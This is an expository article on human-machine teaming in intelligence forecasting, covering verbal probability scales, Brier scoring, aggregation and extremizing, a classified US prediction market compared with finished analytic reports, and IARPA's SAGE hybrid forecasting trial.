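# Human-machine teaming in intelligence forecasting

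## How intelligence forecasts are made, scored and combined

Intelligence forecasting is the part of intelligence analysis that estimates how likely future events are, such as the collapse of a ceasefire or the fall of a government. Professional analysts make these estimates from secret and open sources. Since about 2010, large groups of volunteers have also made them in tournaments funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. AI systems now produce probabilities for the same kinds of question. Human-machine teaming is any arrangement in which people and an AI system share the work, and a hybrid forecast is one to which both contributed.

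An agency that uses all of these has to decide how to combine them and who checks the result before a policymaker reads it. Most of the public evidence on both questions comes from tournaments and experiments with open information, and it is uncertain how far that evidence applies to classified work.

### One question from request to delivery

Suppose a minister asks whether the government of a particular country will fall within six months. The analyst first has to learn what decision the answer will inform, a skill listed in the UK government's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*. An embassy planning an evacuation needs a different assessment from a treasury weighing a loan. The analyst then has to define the terms, since "fall" could mean a lost confidence vote, a resignation or a coup. Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*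 (2025), named for the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a judgement should be falsifiable, with a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. A crowd of forecasters needs the same precision, because someone must later rule on whether the event happened, so it can start work as soon as the analyst has settled the wording.

During collection, the agency gathers intercepts, agents' reports, diplomatic cables and press coverage. In 2015 ODNI, the office that oversees the US agencies, issued *Analytic Standards*, better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. It requires analysts to identify critical gaps and work with collectors to fill them. An AI system can translate, sort or summarise reports at this stage, which affects what the analyst sees even if the system never produces a probability. Volunteers outside government cannot see most of this material, though US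 agencies have also run a classified prediction market among their own staff.

In the analysis stage, the analyst compares hypotheses (for example, the coalition holds, a partner leaves, or the army intervenes) and states the assumptions behind each. Crowd forecasts, which combine many people's separate forecasts into one probability, fit most naturally at this stage, as do AI forecasts. An AI system can also propose hypotheses the analyst has missed.

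Reviewers then check the draft against the agency's standards. If an AI system wrote any of it, this review is the natural place for human validation, which is a check by a person with the power to change or stop the output. An assessment that passes review is finished intelligence, ready for decision makers.

Both countries' standards require analysts to deliver a product in time for the customer to use it, and to explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones. A crowd forecast can keep changing after the date on a finished assessment, so an analyst who cites one should say when it was made. An explanation of events may also be more useful to the customer than the forecast. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), a review from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, quotes the forecaster Michael Story on the British government's response to COVID-19. Story said that Dominic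 Cummings, then an adviser to the prime minister, got some of his most useful material from people explaining what was going on, not from forecasts.

### Probability in words

A minister will probably read a word where the analyst had a number in mind, and the word alone can mislead. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the unusually accurate amateurs known as superforecasters, told a June 2026 panel that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80% (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). To address this, the US and British governments have each tied a short list of terms to percentage bands. The US list is in Directive 203, and the British list, the PHIA Probability Yardstick, is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

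| US terms | US band | UK term | UK band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance / remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely / improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to below 50% |
| Likely / probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
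| Very likely / highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to below 100% |

The US and British scales for expressing probability in words differ. A 40% chance that the government falls is "unlikely" on the US scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The British scale also has gaps between its bands, so a crowd forecast of 22% has no exact term. The US bands share endpoints, so 20% belongs to two of them.

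The British guidance justifies using words instead of numbers by saying that most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and that a figure such as 55% would look too precise. This concern is reasonable for one analyst's hunch, but less persuasive for a crowd or a model with a long record of scored forecasts. Converting their forecasts into words loses information, since 56% and 79% both become "likely" on the US scale.

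The British and US systems both separate likelihood from confidence, which reflects the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind an estimate. British analysts rate confidence High, Moderate or Low based on the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. US analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A bare probability from a crowd or an AI system comes with no confidence rating, so the analyst has to supply one.

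### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, named after the US Weather Bureau meteorologist who proposed it. In the version most people now learn, given in University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, an outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and the score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome over all the questions. Lower scores are better. If an analyst gives the government an 80% chance of falling, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it falls and 0.64 if it survives. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

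Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared errors for every possible outcome, including the event not happening. The same successful 80% forecast then scores (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08, and the worst possible score is 2 instead of 1. Studies use both scales. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024), for instance, uses the 0-to-2 version. For yes-or-no questions, halving a score on the 0-to-2 scale converts it to the 0-to-1 scale, so a 0.30 in one study may represent the same accuracy as a 0.15 in another.

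Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to misreport their opinions, and his score achieves this. For example, someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 (on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better) from saying 70%, and 0.30 from saying 100%.

One outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. Checking calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, requires many questions. About 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70% should happen. A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing almost nothing about individual cases. In an invented example, two forecasters answer the same 40 questions about whether a government will fall, and 12 of the governments do.

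| Forecaster | Forecast | Questions | Governments that fell | Brier score, 0-to-1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 40 | 12 (30%) | 0.21 |
| B | 10% | 30 | 3 (10%) | 0.09 |
| B | 90% | 10 | 9 (90%) | 0.09 |

Both are perfectly calibrated. A has only repeated the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, which does not help the minister tell a shaky government from a stable one. B's forecasts also have resolution, the ability to separate cases that end differently. Brier made the same point about rain forecasts, arguing that a good match with observed frequencies does not establish usefulness and that the most useful forecasts generally lie near the ends of the scale.

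Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. If governments fall in only 5% of cases, a forecaster who says 5% every time scores under 0.05 without any insight. A Brier score is therefore most informative when two methods answer the same questions at the same time, or when the study reports what a constant base-rate forecast would have scored.

### Why averages help, and why they are often too cautious

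Aggregation combines several forecasts into one, most simply by averaging them. Atanasov and colleagues say averaging works because people hold different information, which the average pools, and make errors in different directions, which partly cancel.

Averaging forecasts cancels more error when the forecasters' errors are independent. If each of 100 forecasters typically misses by 20 percentage points and their errors are independent, the typical error of the average is 20/√100, or 2 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because everyone reads the same newspapers, it is about 11 points, and adding another 900 forecasters would barely reduce it. The same applies to adding an AI forecast to a crowd's. An AI system whose mistakes differ from the crowd's can improve the average even if it is somewhat less accurate, but one that makes the same mistakes adds very little.

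Averages of probabilities also tend to be too close to 50%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, trace this to two causes. The first is that the probability scale is bounded. If the best available estimate is 90%, a forecaster can err upwards by at most 10 points but downwards by as much as 90, so random error pulls the mean towards the middle. Taking the median largely avoids this. The second is that sensible forecasters keep their estimates closer to 50% because they know they are missing information, which affects the median too. If everyone says 60% based on different evidence, someone who could see all the evidence could justify a much higher probability.

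*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example in which two experts forecast the next flip of a coin whose bias could be anything. Each has seen one earlier flip come up heads, so each should give heads a 2/3 chance. If they saw the same flip, the right combined forecast is also 2/3. If they saw different flips, the combined evidence is two heads and the right forecast is 3/4, but averaging still gives 2/3. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) attributes the general fault in averaging to double counting the experts' shared starting point, which each forecast already includes.

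The remedy is extremizing, which moves the averaged forecast closer to 0% or 100%. Baron and colleagues use the formula t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), where p is the average and a sets how far the forecast moves. With a = 2.5, the value they plot, 60% becomes 73% and 70% becomes 89%. With a = 1, nothing changes. They also report cases where the best value was below 1, which moves the forecast towards 50%, presumably because the original judgements were far too extreme. If every forecaster already has all the available information and knows it, there is no missing information to correct for. Analysts who have read the same file may be closer to that condition than scattered volunteers are, so an agency should be wary of using a value of a from a public tournament.

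Rare events need even more care, because the formula pushes every forecast below 50% towards zero. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) argues that the push should start from the base rate. If it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast is 30%, the evidence points towards rain and the combined forecast should be higher than 30%. For the minister's question, suppose that comparable governments fall in 5% of six-month periods and that the crowd averages 15%. The standard formula with a = 2.5 turns 15% into about 1%. Applying the same exponent to the odds relative to the base rate turns it into about 52%. An exponent that large is probably far too strong here, but the example shows how much a statistical setting can change the result. On the US scale, the minister could read "almost no chance", "very unlikely" or "roughly even chance" from the same set of human forecasts.

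### Polls and markets

Organisers commonly collect a crowd's forecasts through a prediction market or a prediction poll. In a market, people trade contracts that pay out if the event happens. When a contract that pays $1 if the government falls trades at $0.30, the market's forecast is about 30%. The price combines the traders' views, and traders who do well gain money, which gives them more influence over the price. In a poll, each person states a probability directly, an algorithm combines the answers, and everyone gets an accuracy score once the outcome is known. The organisers choose how to combine the forecasts, and can give more weight to recent ones or to people with better records.

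*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* describes an experiment that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction markets or prediction polls, covering 261 events in a geopolitical tournament. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. Polls were more accurate than markets when forecasters worked in teams and the researchers weighted them by past performance, discounted old forecasts and recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions. Pavel Atanasov, who worked on the experiment, put the reduction in error at 10 to 20 percent in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*. He added that nobody yet knew whether thousands of traders with serious money at stake would do better.

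The market in that experiment matched buyers with sellers, a design that works poorly when few people trade. Some markets instead use an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. In a later comparison with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, Atanasov and colleagues found the automated design more accurate, especially on questions with little activity. An agency with a small pool of cleared staff would have good reason to prefer that design. The researchers also compared automated markets with team polls and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. The choice of forecasters mattered more, since small crowds with top track records beat crowds about three times as large in both markets and polls.

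### Four divisions of labour

Adding an AI system to this process raises the question of who sets the final probability. For example, the crowd might give 20% on the minister's question and the AI system 10%.

An analyst can treat the AI output as one input among several. The analyst considers the AI system's 10% alongside the cables and the crowd's 20%, decides how much weight to give the AI figure, writes the judgement and is accountable for it. If the analyst ignores that figure, it does not affect the judgement, however accurate it is.

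In a looser arrangement, a forecaster consults an AI by asking for base rates, testing an argument, and asking what would change the estimate, then revises. The final number is still the person's, but the conversation may have shaped the reasoning behind it, so it is hard to tell how much of the forecast is independent human judgement. If a hundred forecasters consult the same model, their errors may become more alike, which would reduce the benefit of averaging their forecasts.

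A formula can also combine the crowd's forecast with the AI system's, so that nobody has to decide case by case. With 60% of the weight on the crowd and 40% on the AI system, the hybrid forecast is 16%. People still choose the weights, ideally based on how the crowd and the system scored on similar questions. The method is easy to test, but its result is hard to explain to a minister because nobody reached 16% through a line of reasoning.

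When an AI drafts and a human validates, the AI produces the assessment, including its probability, and a person approves, edits or rejects it. The reviewer may accept an output that needed correction, which is called overreliance, or may replace a good estimate with a worse one. An agency could measure both errors by recording the draft and approved probabilities and scoring each when the question resolves.

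The review *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting* finds that hybrids often improve accuracy, but this does not settle which arrangement to choose. The review also finds that large gaps remain in how people calibrate their trust in the machine and in how designers handle correlated forecasts. It holds that AI underperforms where data are sparse and that human judgement remains critical there. This may change. Tetlock told the June 2026 panel that AI may soon come very close to the best human forecasters or surpass them. On the same panel Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, wanted to use prediction up to the point of decision, with human judgement and responsibility before anyone acts. Her condition applies to the decision, so an agency could meet it under any of the four arrangements, including one where no person had altered the forecast.

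## Crowd forecasts inside US intelligence agencies

Between 2010 and 2020, US intelligence analysts could have used crowd probabilities as one input among several. IARPA funded a public forecasting tournament and helped launch a prediction market on the classified network. Both produced forecasts that compared well with the agencies' own analysis, but analysts hardly ever cited them. Some of the reasons for this also apply to AI forecasts.

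### The tournament and the classified market

The tournament was part of Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a programme that ran from 2010 to 2015 to find better ways of collecting and combining forecasts. Members of one team recall in Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?* that IARPA chose five university and industry teams. The teams drew their forecasters from the general public.

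The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and his fellow psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the competition. It trained volunteers to use base rates and watch for common biases, grouped them into teams, and gave more weight to forecasts from people with good records. Each year it called the top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and put them in teams together. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, say the project was 35% to 72% more accurate than the other four teams.

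The Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM), a classified market, opened in 2010 under ODNI and IARPA. Participants traded points because real money could have created conflicts of interest. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on the market. Only several hundred took part regularly. Participants could read secret reporting and chose which questions to answer.

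### The market against finished reports

In the most direct test of the market, Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 reports that analysts from several agencies had written together, and posted them as questions on the market. The reports gave likelihoods in words, so the researchers asked five experienced analysts to estimate the probabilities they implied. They then compared those estimates with the market's prices on the same day. On average, the market was 0.302 away from the outcome and the reports were 0.416 away.

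The market had newer information, since between 13 and 237 days passed before the researchers posted a report's forecasts. This does not seem to explain the whole gap, because newer information should have helped the market most against the oldest reports. Instead, the market's lead was largest for the most recent reports and almost vanished for those more than 50 days old. When the readers adjusted the reports' forecasts for current events, the average error fell only to 0.394.

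A more serious difficulty is that readers had to translate the reports' words into numbers. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, their interpretations differed by at least 50 percentage points. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, argued that the study could not support its conclusion. He found that the worse readers were at forecasting, the less accurate the reports looked when they interpreted them, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five readers. Some of the reports' measured error may therefore come from the readers. However, a minister would have to make the same translation, so the ambiguity is a flaw in the reports as well as a problem for the study.

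Neither source was well calibrated.

| Forecast | Reports: questions | Reports: share that happened | Market: questions | Market: share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 19 | 21% | 33 | 3% |
| 20–40% | 29 | 3% | 35 | 11% |
| 40–60% | 22 | 9% | 10 | 30% |
| 60–80% | 24 | 33% | 15 | 27% |
| 80–100% | 5 | 60% | 6 | 100% |

These counts imply that about 18 of the 99 events happened, far fewer than either source expected. A constant forecast of 18% would have had a Brier score of about 0.15 on the 0-to-1 scale. If each forecast is treated as the middle of its band, the market scores roughly 0.14 and the reports roughly 0.22. The market thus did only slightly better than a constant forecast, although nobody could have known the right constant in advance.

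Other intelligence reports have done better. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) examined 2,013 forecasts with verbal probabilities and found very good calibration, with some underconfidence. Stastny and Lehner suspected that the questions in their own study were unusually hard. Their study is decent evidence that the market beat one set of reports, but it cannot show how accurate intelligence analysis is in general.

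### The claim that amateurs beat analysts by 30%

In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius, citing a participant in the project, reported that the tournament's top forecasters had performed about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts. By the following April, The Washington Times (2014) was repeating a version from NPR about the best 1% of volunteers. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes Tetlock putting the margin over the classified market at 25 or 30 percent.

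The evidence usually cited for the claim is an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues, covering 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. On a measure based on the Brier score, Good Judgment's error was 0.15, 34.7% lower than the classified market's 0.23. The study cannot be the full basis of Ignatius's newspaper story, because fewer than a fifth of its questions had closed when he wrote it. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler say they do not know what data he saw.

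The study compared forecasts from a Good Judgment algorithm, All Surveys Logit, with prices in the analysts' market. The algorithm took recent forecasts from poll participants, weighted them by past accuracy, expertise and psychological test results, and then moved the result closer to 0 or 100 percent. The participants included thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as the superforecasters. The study did not compare superforecasters with individual analysts. Good Judgment now accepts this description and says it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst.

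*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review that a research consultancy posted partly under forum names, raises the main objection, which is that the two sides combined their forecasts differently. Good Judgment also ran a prediction market for its volunteers, which did about as well as the analysts' market. Two of the same reviewers, writing for IFP, put the like-for-like advantage at 10% and say it was not statistically significant. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. Much of the 34.7% therefore probably came from the algorithm that combined the volunteers' forecasts, and nobody has reported how the analysts would have scored if their forecasts had been combined the same way.

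The reviewers also note that the researchers picked Good Judgment's most accurate method after seeing the results. Goldstein's team replied that several other methods came within 2% of it, which largely answers the complaint. The scoring rule is a more serious concern because it rewarded poll participants for raising their probabilities on questions that could resolve early, while the markets used a different rule. This may have made Good Judgment look better than it was.

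It is also unclear how expert the analysts were on the questions they answered. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on forecasting for government, said in the discussion of the review that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been trading on the price of the rouble, perhaps as a break from work. He added that a classified market will always have limited participation, which makes its prices less reliable.

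Volunteers without security clearances roughly matched a prediction market of intelligence staff, and a good algorithm did considerably better than either. Secret information evidently gave little advantage on those questions, but it can matter a great deal on others. US intelligence was warning from early December 2021 of a notable risk that Russia would invade Ukraine, and later of a very high one. IFP notes that users of the public forecasting site Metaculus did not put the chance above 50% until mid-February 2022.

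### Why analysts rarely used the forecasts

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals between June 2021 and May 2022 to find out why the forecasts had so little effect. The interviewees ranged from regional analysts to a National Security Advisor, with a median of 12 years in government, and all knew of the market or of ACE. The researchers report that finished analysis cited the platforms about twice a year, a figure based on one interviewee's estimate of 10 to 20 citations over the market's whole life. No interviewee knew of any attempt to use forecasts from ACE's polls in a finished report, although the agencies circulated Good Judgment's training material.

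The researchers sorted the answers into five obstacles, and one answer could count towards several.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, and no office is responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision makers cannot act on a numerical probability |
| Perceived efficacy | 48% | Analysts and readers do not know the platforms' record |
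| Ease of use | 8% | Analysts have no time to try a new platform |
| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrust an unfamiliar method |

These percentages are less precise than they look. The main question was how to get new forecasting initiatives past the research stage, so the researchers had to infer obstacles from the remedies people proposed. They also recruited participants mostly through people already connected with forecasting research. A low figure shows only that few participants raised a problem, and more may have had it.

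Analysts build careers on knowing a subject, but the market gave a senior specialist's opinion no extra weight for rank. It could also leave a record of who had been wrong. Tetlock told the June 2026 panel at Harvard Kennedy School that the best a high-status expert can do in a numerical contest is tie. One former analyst said he had assumed the market's users were bored people without a real job. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, by Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, reports that many in the intelligence community resist scientific measurement of accuracy and prefer critical review. *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, by Friedman and Zeckhauser, says the agencies did not systematically assess the accuracy of their estimates. Without accuracy scores for ordinary analysis, managers had no simple way to see that the market was more accurate.

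The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for the whole intelligence community, took charge of the prediction market for a time and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system was outside a research agency's mission. No other office took over, and the funding ended in 2020. One interviewee said that no one took responsibility because everyone shared it.

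Some interviewees doubted that better probabilities would change anything. One said that most major foreign policy choices don't depend on whether an event has a 20% or 40% chance of happening. Another thought the questions on the platforms were chosen for what could be measured instead of what policymakers needed to know. Samotin and colleagues reply that even a difference between 30% and 35% in a crowd forecast carries reliable information, and that experiments have found such details can influence national security professionals. Both sides may be right, since a small difference matters much more to an official deciding how much to spend on a precaution than to one who would act the same way at either number.

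The researchers counted only two interviewees' answers as concern about transparency, but the concern was probably more common. When asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most interviewees wanted an explanation of the method, and others wanted to know who the forecasters were or what evidence they had used. One interviewee, whose answer was classified under lack of interest, said that readers struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it. He added that the market's output was hard to cite under the agencies' rules for documenting sources.

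Stastny and Lehner's experiment offers some support for this demand for reasons. Readers in the experiment also gave their own probabilities before and after reading each report. In 37 cases a reader moved away from the report's forecast, and in 32 of those the new estimate was more accurate. The readers apparently learned something from the analysis that its authors had not fully used in their own forecast. The number of cases is small, but a market price alone could not have helped readers in this way.

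### Which obstacles would also block AI forecasts

Samotin and colleagues expect AI tools to meet many of the same obstacles. Better technology will probably help least with ownership. Even if every analyst could see an AI forecast, the agency wouldn't know how far to trust it unless someone chose the questions, stored the forecasts before the outcomes were known, and judged what happened. That work needs a budget and an office, just as the market did.

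The problem of incentives would change more with AI. Like a crowd forecast, a scored AI forecast can be compared with an analyst's judgement, which is awkward for the analyst. But an analyst can consult a model privately and take credit for a better estimate, which was harder to do in a prediction market shared with colleagues. AI could therefore spread through an agency much faster than crowd forecasting did but be cited even less, which would make its effect on accuracy very difficult to measure.

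AI forecasts avoid the problem of thin participation because they do not need hundreds of busy people to keep trading. They are also cheap enough to cover many more questions, including the exact one a policymaker has asked. This makes forecasts more relevant, but some relevant questions may never be scorable. For example, a policymaker may want to know how likely a ceasefire is if the United States imposes sanctions. The answer may be useful at the time, but nobody can score it if the United States never imposes them.

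An AI system can also give reasons for every forecast. This would appear to answer the interviewees' complaint, but fluent reasons are only useful if they accurately reflect how the system reached its number. The platforms' record was unknown, but analysts today are much more likely to have heard that AI can forecast than their predecessors were to have heard of superforecasters. Even if a system had a good public record, an agency would still have to test how it performs on the agency's own questions with secret reporting.

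### Proposals to try again

*Collaborative Intelligence*, a Federation of American Scientists memo for the US administration that took office in 2025, recommends that ODNI start a new crowd-forecasting programme. It would build on ACE and on IARPA's later Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which combined human and machine forecasts. A federally funded research centre would run a pilot with partners such as the National Security Council or the State Department. Officials who need the forecasts would help write the questions, and the results would appear in regular intelligence briefings. The memo also proposes dashboards showing the reasoning behind each forecast and where forecasters disagree, followed by reviews of how forecasts affected decisions.

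This responds well to the complaints about relevance and missing reasons. FAS says the IARPA tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and resolve, at the expense of relevance to policy. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, similarly told the June 2026 panel that researchers often start with the academic literature, when they should start with the questions policymakers care about and ask how forecasting can help. Karger, who leads a project that scores AI systems against superforecasters, was responding to AI's progress, and argued that human forecasting should concentrate on being useful.

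The memo is weaker on who would own the platform. A pilot at an outside research centre could succeed and still end up without a permanent owner, as the classified market did. Interviewees in the Samotin study most often suggested ODNI (ten votes) or the National Intelligence Council (eight) as the owner of a future platform. Many also wanted a senior champion who would ask to see the crowd's forecast in every report. FAS quotes Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, as saying that forecasting strategies even one percentage point more accurately would be worth tens of billions of dollars, given what wars cost. That benefit depends on officials changing their decisions in response, and there is little sign so far that they do.

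Sixty percent of the interviewees thought analysts should have to mention relevant crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents feared that analysts would treat this as a formality. A requirement to explain only large disagreements would take analysts less time and would show readers the crowd's forecast when it matters most.

The classified market is closed and the ACE tournament is over, but a commercial forecasting firm still uses Good Judgment's methods. The FAS memo's possible hosts for the new programme include the RAND Forecasting Initiative, formerly INFER, and a centre at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Their inclusion is evidence of experience with crowd forecasting, but it doesn't show that policymakers read the forecasts.

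The British government has run a forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, modelled on the American ones. According to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, it ranks users by accuracy, and confident forecasts gain more than cautious ones when right and lose more when wrong. A ranking gives skilled forecasters some of the recognition that American analysts lacked, though it does not oblige anyone to use their forecasts. In October 2022, Samotin and colleagues recommended studying Cosmic Bazaar to learn how a platform's design affects whether an agency adopts it.

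## The SAGE trial of a crowd shown statistical forecasts

In 2017 IARPA started the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a research programme to test whether a crowd forecasts better with help from statistical models. It followed the ACE tournament, in which people alone made the forecasts. Competing research teams built platforms where people answered questions about politics, economics, health and science, while software produced forecasts for as many of the same questions as it could. IARPA's summary of the programme, *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, says that the work ended in May 2020 and improved accuracy by 10% over a human-only baseline.

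A group led from the University of Southern California built SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events), one of the competing systems. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports on SAGE's randomized trial, which ran from April to November 2019. The trial is now dated, because no language model produced any of the forecasts. SAGE relied mainly on time-series methods, which extrapolate from a series of past figures, such as monthly prices. These methods cannot use news reports, and they need a suitable series for each question.

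### What the participants saw

The trial had 398 questions, which stayed open for 87 days on average. One was about the price of petrol in Nairobi in November 2019. Each question had between two and five possible answers, and participants divided a probability of 100% among them. A recruitment firm found the participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts, and the most accurate could win prizes of $50 to $200.

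The SAGE team randomly assigned its 547 participants to three groups. The programme's test team used a different platform to run a control group of 538 people from the same pool.

| Group | People | Information on the question page |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 538 | No charts or model forecasts |
| Data | 190 | News articles and a chart of past figures |
| Model | 158 | The same, plus a model's forecast |
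| Adjustable model | 199 | The same, plus tools for changing the model or its forecast |

Charts and model forecasts were available for only 177 of the 398 questions. For the other 221, the three SAGE groups saw nearly the same page.

The crowd saw forecasts from ARIMA, a standard method that predicts a series from its own recent values and errors. IARPA did not allow the teams to tune models by hand for individual questions, and new data sources sometimes arrived only a couple of hours before the questions opened. Simple models usually beat complex ones under these conditions. The most accurate was an average of ARIMA and exponential smoothing, a method that gives recent figures more weight than old ones.

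The team included the adjustable model to test a remedy for algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer advice from a person to identical advice from an algorithm. People also tend to forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a person's. Earlier experiments had found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change it, even slightly.

### How SAGE combined the forecasts

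SAGE calculated a combined forecast for each open question every day. It first kept only the latest 40% of the human forecasts and gave less weight to the older ones among those. Otherwise, a forecast made before an important event could count as much as one made afterwards.

It then gave more weight to people whose past forecasts had been accurate. An accuracy record takes months to build, so it also gave more weight to people who revised their forecasts often and in small steps, and to those who wrote longer explanations with more sources and figures.

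SAGE next moved each person's forecast towards the middle, because individuals tend to be overconfident, and then extremized the average to correct for excessive caution. The version that scored best made the average less extreme at the start of the season and only slightly more extreme by the end.

Finally, SAGE added the model's forecast, treating it as if it came from several people of average skill. In the best version, a model counted as eight people on time-series questions and as four on other questions, where the models were cruder.

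Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that petrol in Nairobi will rise above some price, and everyone in the crowd says 30%. Leaving out the other adjustments, the combined forecast from the model and twelve average forecasters is (12 × 30 + 8 × 60) / 20 = 42%. With only two forecasters, it is (2 × 30 + 8 × 60) / 10 = 54%, and with a hundred it is about 32%.

The team had first tried giving the model a fixed weight relative to the crowd, such as a quarter of the crowd's weight. This would produce 36% however many people had answered. Counting the model as a set number of people makes more sense, because the model then has the most influence when few people have made forecasts.

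### Where the improvement came from

SAGE's best official method had an average Brier score of 0.3065, against 0.3398 for the best control method. These scores use the 0-to-2 scale, with a variant for ordered answers that penalises near misses less than larger errors. The improvement is just under 10%, in line with IARPA's claim for the programme. It is small compared with how much scores vary, at about an eighth of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.126).

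Both scores also come from the best of many methods, chosen after the results were in. SAGE and the control each had 40 official slots for methods and up to 60 experimental ones. Among the experimental methods the gap was slightly smaller, with SAGE scoring 0.3052 and the control 0.3325.

To see what produced the official gap, the researchers recalculated the season's forecasts with some parts of the winning system left out.

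| Forecasts included | Combination rule | Approximate Brier score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | Control's best | 0.340 | 0% |
| Control group | SAGE's best | 0.330 | 31% |
| Control and SAGE groups | SAGE's best | 0.308 | 97% |
| Control and SAGE groups, plus models | SAGE's best | 0.307 | 100% |

Almost a third of the improvement therefore came from a better way of combining the control group's own forecasts. The control organisers could have made this gain without recruiting anyone or building a model. Benjamin and colleagues think the rule did better mainly because it extremized less, especially early in the season. Good Judgment's lead over the analysts' market probably also owed much to its formula for combining forecasts.

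Adding SAGE's participants closed another two thirds of the gap, but this gain is the hardest to interpret. The winning method used forecasts from both the SAGE and control groups, while the control method used only the control group's. Adding 547 people to 538 roughly doubled the crowd, which might have helped even if none of the newcomers had seen a chart. But many of them did see charts, and some were trained to use a model. The groups that could see model forecasts included 357 of the newcomers, so the models had already influenced some of the "human" forecasts. To separate these effects, the trial would have needed a control crowd of the same size whose members had seen no charts or models.

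Adding the models at the final stage accounted for only about 3% of the gap. That may understate their value, because the last step has the fewest errors left to correct. The crowd was also so large that a model given the weight of eight people would usually have moved the result very little, even after SAGE set aside the older 60% of forecasts. The control and SAGE groups together made nearly 153,000 forecasts, or about 384 per question.

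The models look more useful in a separate analysis of the questions for which SAGE's strongest model was available. On those questions, the combined forecast of people who could see a model's output had a 6% better Brier score than that of people who could not. Including the model's forecast in the combination improved the score by 2 to 3%. None of these individual effects was statistically significant. The trial is reasonable evidence that SAGE as a whole beat this control, but weak evidence that the statistical forecasts were the reason.

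### Who benefited from seeing a model

The effect on individual participants was less encouraging. To compare people who had answered different questions, the researchers rescaled the scores so that the average on each question was zero. A negative score is better than average.

| Group | Mean | Median | Best quarter scored at or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Data | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
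| Model | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Adjustable model | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

The control group had the best mean and median scores, although it saw neither charts nor models. The groups with models were ahead only among the best scores. Their lead was largest on questions with charts, where skilled forecasters who saw a model's forecast scored −0.618, against −0.545 in the control group. The researchers conclude that seeing a model helps skilled forecasters but not average ones.

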